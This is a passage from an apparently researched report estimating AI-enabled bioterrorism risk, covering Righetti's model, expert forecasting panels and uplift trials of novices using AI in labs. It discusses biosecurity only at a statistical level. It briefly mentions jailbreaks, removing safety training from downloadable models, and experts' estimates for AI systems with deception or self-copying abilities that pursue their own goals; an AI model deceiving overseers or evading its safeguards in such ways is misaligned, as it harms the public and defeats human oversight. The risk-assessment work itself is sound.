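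A trial would measure only one of the changes that Righetti makes to his inputs. Applying them one after another, with the success rates from his parameter section, shows how much depends on the others:

| Change to the model | Annual risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Share of science graduates able rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Share of PhDs able rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
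| Share of everyone else able rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Twice as many science graduates and others try | 1.13% |

The trial result accounts for about a third of the increase. Nearly half comes from the last line, his guess that more people would try if they knew that AI improved their chances. The exact split depends on the order in which the changes are applied, since each one multiplies the effect of the others. The second threshold adds nothing to the increase. The less capable people whom AI helps through the laboratory stage should do worse at the practical stage, but he assumes that AI's help with planning roughly cancels this out.

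According to Righetti, the two main sources of uncertainty are how many PhDs would try and how bad the worst epidemics could be. His range for the first is 0.03 to 3 per million. At the low end, with everything else unchanged, the two thresholds raise the risk 17-fold, from 0.05% to 0.9%. At the high end they less than triple it, from 1.2% to 3.2%. The sevenfold increase is therefore no more certain than the baseline. The number of percentage points AI adds varies less, from 0.9 to 2.0 across the whole range.

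The estimated death toll depends on how one treats extreme cases. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but this falls to 0.4 to 1.1 million if one ignores epidemics that kill more than 100 million. He also considered a third threshold, at which AI or another tool helps discover more dangerous viruses. Crossing this threshold raises the annual risk only to 1.3% but expected deaths to about 50,000 a year, mainly because he assumes the average epidemic would then kill four times as many people.

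His sensitivity tests show why changing one parameter at a time can mislead. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if science graduates' success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if the share of them who try rises to one per million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise. Trials of AI's usefulness can't detect this interaction because they recruit volunteers rather than terrorists.

### What the reviewers changed

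Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They read a draft of the evidence, gave their own range for every parameter, saw the result the model calculated from their answers, and could then override that result. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.1% a year (0.01% to 1%), rising to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) if AI crossed both thresholds. Their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

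The specialists mainly expected AI to help fewer people than Righetti estimated. They put the number who could carry out an attack at 350,000 in the raised case, about a third of his figure. Three reviewers declined to assume that more people would try, and one called the idea too speculative. The superforecasters thought attempts were already more common than Righetti did, about three times as common among science graduates.

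Agreement to within a factor of two gives his estimates only limited support, because the reviewers had read them first and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. Some of the reviewers' individual ranges did not overlap. The larger survey is a better check, since its respondents had not seen his figures. Their closest comparable answers were 0.3%, rising to about 2%, though these also included laboratory accidents. The survey is still not fully independent of his estimates, because he used other answers from it to set his parameters.

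People who quote the study may be quoting either set of numbers. GovAI's web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, presents 0.1% rising to 0.6% as the author's own conclusion, but in the full report those are the reviewers' figures.

### What the model leaves out

The model does not cover states, organized groups with more people and money, chemical weapons, or biological agents that don't spread from person to person. A well-funded group could kill on a very large scale even with an agent that doesn't spread this way. Righetti therefore suggests reading his result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI at these thresholds. His headline figures also count only deaths, not illness or economic damage.

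Other omissions raise the estimate. The raised case assumes that AI companies and governments add no safeguards, because he wants to show how much safeguards would reduce the risk. He also gives no probability that AI crosses the thresholds by a particular date, so the figure of 1.05% a year applies only if AI crosses them. If that happened halfway through the decade and nobody added safeguards, five years at 0.15% and five at 1.05% would add up to a risk of about 6% over the decade. With effective safeguards, the total would stay nearer 1.5%.

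### Pricing scenarios like an insurer

A model like this can only estimate the risk of a pathway that somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to keep adding new ones. Their precedent is a US government program in which insurers estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One scenario described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta, and specified the street corner and the wind direction.

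In their version, one team writes detailed stories of AI disasters, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often each would happen and how much damage it would do. The organizer adds these estimates to a running total, publishes it, and commissions the next story. Each round adds estimates for a disaster that nobody had previously imagined.

The underlying mathematics is a compound Poisson process, a standard tool in insurance. Disasters of one kind arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes a loss Z of random size. If N(t) disasters have happened by time t, the total loss is

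X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If the average loss is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. The variance, which measures how much the annual loss varies, is λ × (σ² + ξ²), where σ is the standard deviation of a single loss. For example, if a disaster happens once a century on average and costs an average of $100 billion, with a standard deviation of $100 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The standard deviation of the annual loss is about $14 billion, because about 99 years in 100 have no disaster and all the losses fall in the remaining one. Righetti's model has the same form for a single scenario. His first five parameters give λ, and deaths take the place of Z.

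Carpenter and colleagues show that an analyst who looks only at past events will underestimate the total. If the analyst still notices a fraction π of the imagined risk, the shortfall is (1 − π) × λ × ξ. With π at a quarter, the analyst in the example misses $750 million of the $1 billion. But the proof assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the imagined losses, but acknowledge that these losses can't be checked against reality. If underwriters consistently overprice frightening stories, the process can be less accurate than the historical record.

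To guard against this, they want the writers and underwriters to work independently, and they want stories with enough causal detail to expose implausible steps. But every added detail makes a story less likely, as it does in *AI 2027*, so the underwriters would have to price a whole set of similar attacks without counting any twice. The Atlanta exercise also asked insurers mainly for the size of the loss, which is only half of the problem. The frequency of an unprecedented attack is harder to estimate, and it depends on how many people would try, the same unknown that dominates Righetti's model.

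### The charge of false precision

An annual probability such as 0.15% is mostly judgment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to derive common danger thresholds for AI companies from expected harm. For cyberattacks, it could start from records of breaches and losses. For biological attacks, it used the same formula (attempts × chance of success × harm) but gave no values for attempts or harm, and concluded that the evidence was too thin to set any threshold. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that nobody has observed values for any of the formula's three terms. Experts can refine their guesses but can't test them against results, and a few decades without an attack would not show whether the annual probability was 0.15% or 1%.

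Choosing a model's structure also takes judgment. A model that includes only one of several ways to complete a step understates the risk, as with the different routes to an AI takeover. Models with similar structures can also give different answers. Righetti points out that two researchers used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

The usual reply is that the numbers show where people disagree. Someone who thinks 1% a year is too high has to decide whether to doubt that 11% of graduates could make a virus, that attempts would double, or that the chance of spread is 20%. Trials could settle the first and police files might help with the second, but the third depends on research that few people are allowed to see. Anterola and colleagues defend their own failed attempt at such an estimate in the same way, saying it showed them that they lacked a test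 that covers a whole attack, that several companies accept, and that the best models have not already mastered.

This is a good reason to build such models, but 0.15% is still an estimate rather than a finding. Some decisions don't depend much on the exact figure. Righetti values the extra deaths in his raised case at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that prevented most of them for $1 billion a year would be worth buying anywhere in that range. Whether to buy one that cost $200 billion a year would depend on guesses that nobody can yet check.

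## How expert panels put numbers on catastrophe

Righetti split an attack into steps and estimated each one. Members of expert panels usually each give a probability for the whole event, and the organizers combine the answers, a procedure called expert elicitation. Panelists can allow for routes to disaster that no model includes, but readers can't see which routes a panelist had in mind.

Three large panels published results between July 2025 and summer 2026. Their probabilities range from 0.08% to 62% because the organizers asked about events that would kill anywhere from 50 people to hundreds of millions, over periods from one year to several decades.

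### An epidemic that people cause

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the survey from which Righetti took some of his parameters. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by attack or by laboratory accident. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

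The panelists answered again under 13 assumptions about what language models could do by early 2026. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% without any assumption, and at 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Several other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave much the same answers.

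Most participants thought no model would do this well on the virology test until after 2030. But the institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, before the survey results were published. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, about long-form questions on biological threats.

A later survey suggests that the experts' estimate is still below 1.5%. After o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different panels, so we can't tell whether individuals changed their minds. But people who see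 AI match experts on a test years earlier than expected may decide that the test measured less than they had thought, in which case the original conditional forecast no longer describes their views.

The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI did well on the virology test, but only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The second condition is far more alarming because it concerns what people can do in a laboratory. With 46 experts, the quarter-point difference could be chance, but one would expect the second estimate to be much higher. The experts evidently agreed that more capable AI meant several times more risk, but their answers are a poor guide to which capability matters most.

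The medians also don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

The institute also asked the experts to estimate the risk in the influenza scenario with two safeguards in place. Companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. With both safeguards, the median estimate of the annual risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, eliminating about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. If these annual rates held for a decade, the cumulative risk would be about 4% instead of 12%.

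This is encouraging, but the experts had to assume the safeguards were in place and did not estimate how likely governments are to pass such laws. The protection against jailbreaks also does little if an equally capable model is free to download, because users can remove its safety training.

### Twenty-four risks on one scale

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons expose misunderstandings of the question. Some researchers add a discussion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for instance, has experts talk through their largest disagreements before they give a second estimate.

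*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, run from September to November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030. Each expert rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

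For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies add no new AI safeguards, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, with cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For "dangerous capabilities", the experts gave the catastrophic level an average of 21.5 points, which is the source of the 21.5% probability. This category covers abilities such as deception, hacking, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals.

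MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the research group turned the points into a severity score. It numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and weights each by its probability. For example, a risk with a 10% chance of negligible harm, 20% of minor, 40% of substantial, 20% of severe and 10% of catastrophic would score 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.0. These five risks had the highest scores:

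| Risk | Experts who rated it | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race that leads to unsafe releases) | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
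| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Only 0.05 points separate the five scores, so their order means little. The risks differ more in their estimated chance of catastrophe, but those estimates are still rough. The 95% interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks. These intervals measure how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts could be from the truth.

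False information ranks in the top five because experts expected it to cause substantial or severe harm, although fewer expected a catastrophe. They put the chance of catastrophe higher for AI systems that pursue their own goals, at about 17%, or 9% with mitigations.

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and surveillance at 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth at 21.6%. Weapons and cyberattacks are at or near the top on every measure, but almost three-quarters of the experts left them out of their top three. Some risks ranked very differently on different lists, such as overreliance on AI, which was eighth among the top concerns but only 20th by severity.

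The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 - 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation, because they never asked for a combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. The risks also overlap by definition, since an AI system that helps somebody build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If every catastrophe came from one shared cause, the combined chance could be as low as 21.5%.

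Experts gave lower estimates for every risk in the scenario with mitigations, and roughly halved several of the highest ones. However, the researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another strict licensing. The results therefore show that experts think precautions would help, but not which ones.

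### A tenth of humanity, or fifty people

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its ninth survey of LEAP's members between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the median estimates for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

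The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The survey included no date near 2036, but if the annual risk were constant between 2030 and 2050, the risk by the end of 2036 would be about 0.4% with slow progress and 2.2% with rapid progress.

The panel's forecasts without any assumption about progress were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Giving rapid progress a weight of about a quarter and slow progress the rest reproduces both forecasts (0.24 × 1% + 0.76 × 0.08% ≈ 0.3%, and 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%). This weight is not the panel's probability of rapid progress, since progress could also fall between the two scenarios. With these weights, the rapid scenario accounts for about 80% of the risk before 2030, so someone who thinks rapid progress is twice as likely would raise the 0.3%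 to about 0.5%.

Experts gave a 62% chance that the much smaller disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, would happen by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave it 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 and an even chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these forecasts gives experts about 15% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31% by 2035, and superforecasters about 17% and 35%. These results are approximate because they are products of medians.

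Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Cyberattacks rank high on both the Delphi and LEAP lists. Infrastructure errors and transport accidents probably matter more to LEAP's members because a single train crash can kill 50 people, while few accidents could kill a million.

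### Why the panels disagree

The main results are hard to compare without their conditions:

| Panel | Event | Period | Assumption | Type of average | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk experts | People cause an epidemic that kills over 100,000 | 2028 | None | Median | 0.3% |
| Delphi experts | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | No new safeguards | Mean | 21.5% |
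| LEAP experts | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 or does $100 billion in damage | Mid-2026 to 2031 | None | Product of medians | About 15% |
| LEAP experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | Mid-2026 to 2030 | Rapid progress | Median | 1% |

The Delphi estimate of 21.5% and LEAP's 15% look inconsistent, and the disagreement is larger than the gap between the numbers implies. The Delphi threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high as LEAP's, so reaching it should be much less likely. The Delphi estimate also covers only one of 24 risks, while LEAP's covers everything AI might do.

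Much of it probably comes from the breadth of the Delphi definition. MIT FutureTech gave the experts a table with ten kinds of harm and told them to use the highest level reached by any one kind. A million deaths, a total surveillance state, a global breakdown of trust and continent-wide power failures all counted as catastrophic. Even modest chances add up over ten kinds of harm. If each had an independent 2.4% chance of reaching the catastrophic level, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 - 0.976^10, or about 21.5%.

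The Delphi study also made financial losses easier to count. LEAP asked about a single event, but the Delphi question covered harm "over the next 5 years", so an expert could reasonably add up losses of $20 billion a year. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, though AI played a part in only some of it. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after pilot testers pointed out that it was too low.

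The answers suggest that experts made use of this breadth. Even with mitigations, they gave environmental harm a 12% chance of being catastrophic, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, and gave inequality and unemployment 11%. Few people expect data centers or job losses to kill a million people by 2030, but it is much easier to imagine them causing $100 billion in losses or severe social damage.

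Another part of the gap arises because the Delphi researchers reported means, while LEAP reports medians. The two can differ widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and their median was 5% but their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). If the Delphi answers were equally skewed, their mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of less than 7%. Even if they were much less skewed, with a median about 70% of the mean, that median would match LEAP's 15%. The two panels would still disagree, though, because a million deaths should be far less likely than 50.

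The estimates also depend on how the scenarios are worded. Delphi experts had to assume no new safeguards, while LEAP's members could allow for them. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The simple average of the two Delphi scenarios is about 17% for dangerous capabilities, which is already close to LEAP's figure for the smaller event.

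The two panels may also have attributed harm to AI differently. A reader commenting on *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a post announcing the Delphi results, asked whether AI had increased these risks or had just become associated with them because people now use it for almost everything. Concentrated power and false information existed long before language models. LEAP's members disagreed about the same question. If progress is rapid, the median member attributes to AI two-thirds of this century's risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Members who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming part of every path to catastrophe, while others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were still substantial.

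The answer format could also have raised the Delphi figures. Someone with no opinion who splits 100 points evenly among five levels gives 20% to catastrophe. This may help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, even with mitigations. Those risks include AI that works less well for some groups of people than for others. Nobody has tested this explanation by asking the same experts to write a probability in a blank box.

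Differences between the people on the panels are harder to measure. Saeri et al. invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Most of the other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for such a survey, and many choose their specialty because it worries them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an extreme example from a Harvard event. Before the discussion, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in that survey.

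Expertise alone doesn't account for the high numbers. Superforecasters gave the event with 50 deaths a higher probability than LEAP's experts did, and gave an epidemic about the same probability as the biorisk experts did. But experts have been considerably more worried than superforecasters about the most extreme outcomes, as in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Delphi study had no separate group of superforecasters, so it can't show how much its choice of panelists raised its estimates.

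The broad definition best explains most of the disagreement, because it also accounts for the surprisingly high figures for environmental harm and inequality. The use of means and the assumption of no new safeguards probably explain much of the rest. The 21.5% is therefore almost useless for planning hospital capacity or vaccine stockpiles, and the narrower questions about epidemics and mass deaths are more informative. The Delphi results are better suited to comparing broad areas of policy, as long as readers don't give much weight to small differences in rank.

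### Checking panelists against results

None of these disasters has happened often enough to show which panel is right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop for researchers who build such estimates, lists calibration as a key unresolved problem. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Agreement among panelists doesn't show that they are well calibrated, because panelists who see one another's answers tend to move closer together whether or not the group is right.

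Researchers can still test panelists on related questions whose answers can be checked. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the result of a controlled trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Novices attempted three basic laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

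Virologists made the worst predictions. Their median forecast for the AI group was 40%, compared with 16% for superforecasters. The groups were small and this was a single trial, so it is weak evidence that superforecasters are better at such questions in general. But it shows that knowing a field well doesn't prevent large errors about what novices can do in it.

The errors in the two biorisk surveys also affect the estimated risk in opposite directions. Experts in the first survey underestimated how soon AI would do well on written virology questions, so correcting only that error would raise the estimate. Most forecasters in the second overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, so correcting only that error would lower it.

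Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the researchers asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median rose to 0.7%. It was 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The earlier panel gave a similar estimate, 1.25%, if half of non-experts could make influenza virus, so the two panels agree fairly well about the risk if AI gives beginners real laboratory skills.

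Parry and colleagues also looked separately at the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was 0.18% before they saw the results and 0.10% afterward, about half the figure for the whole group. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

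## Deliberate biological attack with AI help

The trial that surprised those forecasters tested a common warning that AI could give people who want to kill on a large scale the skill they lack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a version from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He suspects that there are many such people and that one of them will eventually act if killing millions becomes easy. He also warned that AI could let people who already have the skill do more harm.

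These two warnings require different evidence, because a beginner needs help with almost every part of the work, while a trained biologist may need help with only one or two. Researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. Most of their studies have tested beginners.

### Written tests and computer tasks

AI does best in the least realistic tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, virologists got 22.1% of the questions in their own specialties right, while the best model got 43.8%. That model, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of the virologists, according to METR. But experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a beginner might not know what to ask or might miss a wrong answer.

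Planning exercises with people have given weaker results. In an early classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots produced worrying information within an hour, but the exercise didn't show whether an internet search would have done as well. Two later studies compared people using a language model and the internet with people using the internet alone. OpenAI's study of 100 people found that GPT-4 gave at most a slight gain, small enough to be due to chance. RAND had teams plan attacks and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

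A newer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. Beginners worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The ratio alone doesn't show how often beginners succeeded, since a rise from 5% to 21% would give about the same ratio as one from 20% to 83%.

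The models often did better alone than the beginners using them, so the beginners were getting less out of AI than it could offer, even at a desk. In a laboratory, people also have to carry out its advice by hand.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had almost no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions on how to do the tasks.

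The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the count is four people with AI and five without. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The groups also attempted two other tasks, and AI users did slightly better on most of the five:

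| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells. It fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants, but met it among the 128 who attended nearly every session. People with AI also completed this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the laboratory work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who is ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next.

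Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest drop in success to a large increase. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The confidence interval for the core tasks extends to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, or about 17%, so the trial makes a ten-point rise, the first danger threshold in Righetti's model, look unlikely but does not quite rule it out.

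An attacker would face difficulties that the participants did not. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, and simplified some of the work. Participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project, and they had nothing to hide. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and get more practice with AI. The participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Heavier users of AI were not significantly more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work.

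### Whether newer models would do better

According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial, and all the models it used are now more than a year old. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, which the industry can afford, but it took four people more than a year of full-time work. METR proposes running such trials twice a year, alongside the quicker tests that companies use before a release.

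The closest thing to a replication is SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of the original data. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines why so few people with AI completed the DNA task. Part of the task is choosing materials, which people can do on a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly but only 12 of them finished, so the main obstacle seemed to be a lack of manual skill.

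The participants' notebooks and conversations with the models showed that, of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials, 27 used the wrong ones in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. The models had often given incorrect advice. Only the other 29 people could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% rather than 21%.

If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have finished the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The true effect would probably be smaller, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The share completing all three core tasks would have risen less, since 82% of the AI group failed to produce the virus.

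Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect if the study were repeated, but the evidence is indirect because better advice helps only if beginners can follow it.

Researchers disagree about how much protection comes from tacit knowledge, meaning skills learned by practice rather than reading. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals rely on it too much as a barrier, because much of the relevant skill is basic. The trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group learned to do it without a teacher or AI. More than four-fifths of each group failed the DNA and virus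 tasks, though some of those failures came from bad advice rather than poor manual skill.

Forecasters in the companion survey thought a sudden jump was unlikely. After the forecasters learned the result, Parry and colleagues asked them about future repeats. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models, whereas they had originally predicted 27% with 2025 models. They made the new forecasts before the reanalysis came out, and 11% for 2030 now looks low.

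Even a fivefold advantage for beginners in a repeat of the trial would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to only 0.7%, about double the 0.3% they gave before they saw the original results. This limited increase makes sense if trained people account for most of the present risk, as they do in Righetti's model.

A repeat of the same size could easily miss the smaller change that the forecasters expect. If the true success rate were 7%, the observed rate in a group of 77 would typically differ from it by about three percentage points by chance, and the forecasts for 2026 and 2030 are four points apart.

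### People who are already trained

Chan and colleagues think people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists already know their own field, so AI mainly helps them work faster, troubleshoot and get started in neighboring subjects.

Planning exercises fit this view. In OpenAI's test of GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among people with a PhD and by 0.25 among students, though both gains could have been due to chance. Anthropic ran an exercise with 33 PhD-level biologists and reported in 2026 that they scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and turning a written plan into a finished experiment would take much more work.

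As of May 2026, no published laboratory trial had compared trained biologists with and without AI. Chan and colleagues describe junior researchers who successfully edited genes with CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents that plans such experiments, but we can't tell from this how well the researchers would have done without it.

The lack of studies of trained people is the most serious gap in the evidence, because they are the most likely to succeed and may gain the most from AI. METR explains that this gap is hard to fill because teams of experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs much closer oversight.

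Existing tests may also miss what experts can do with several tools at once. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped to fund the Active Site trial, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents combined with biological design tools may have abilities that neither has alone. Design tools are hard for outsiders to use now, but Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects agents to start operating them for people within a few years.

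### Why attacks have been rare

American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera counts the 2001 attack as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s.

This record is reassuring, but it rules out only very high risks. If the chance of a deliberate epidemic had been 7% a year, we would still have had about a 5% chance of going 40 years without one (0.93^40). The forecasts in dispute are mostly below 1% a year, too low for this record to test, so we need to know why attacks are rare and whether AI changes those reasons.

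Disease is a poor weapon for most purposes. Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals, notes that attackers can't control when a disease spreads or whom it reaches, and can't easily protect their own side without giving themselves away. Bombs, guns and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable. AI does little to change this because it makes the alternatives easier too.

This argument applies best to people with a political or military goal. It is much weaker for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't care who dies. Such people are rare, but Amodei's warning is mainly about them.

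Motive and skill also rarely occur in the same person. AI could weaken this protection by reducing the skill a motivated person needs, but how much that matters depends on how many people already have that skill. Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans have the expertise and access to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, or up to three times as many including the private sector. Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute estimated 40 to 70 in universities. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone could keep a long project secret.

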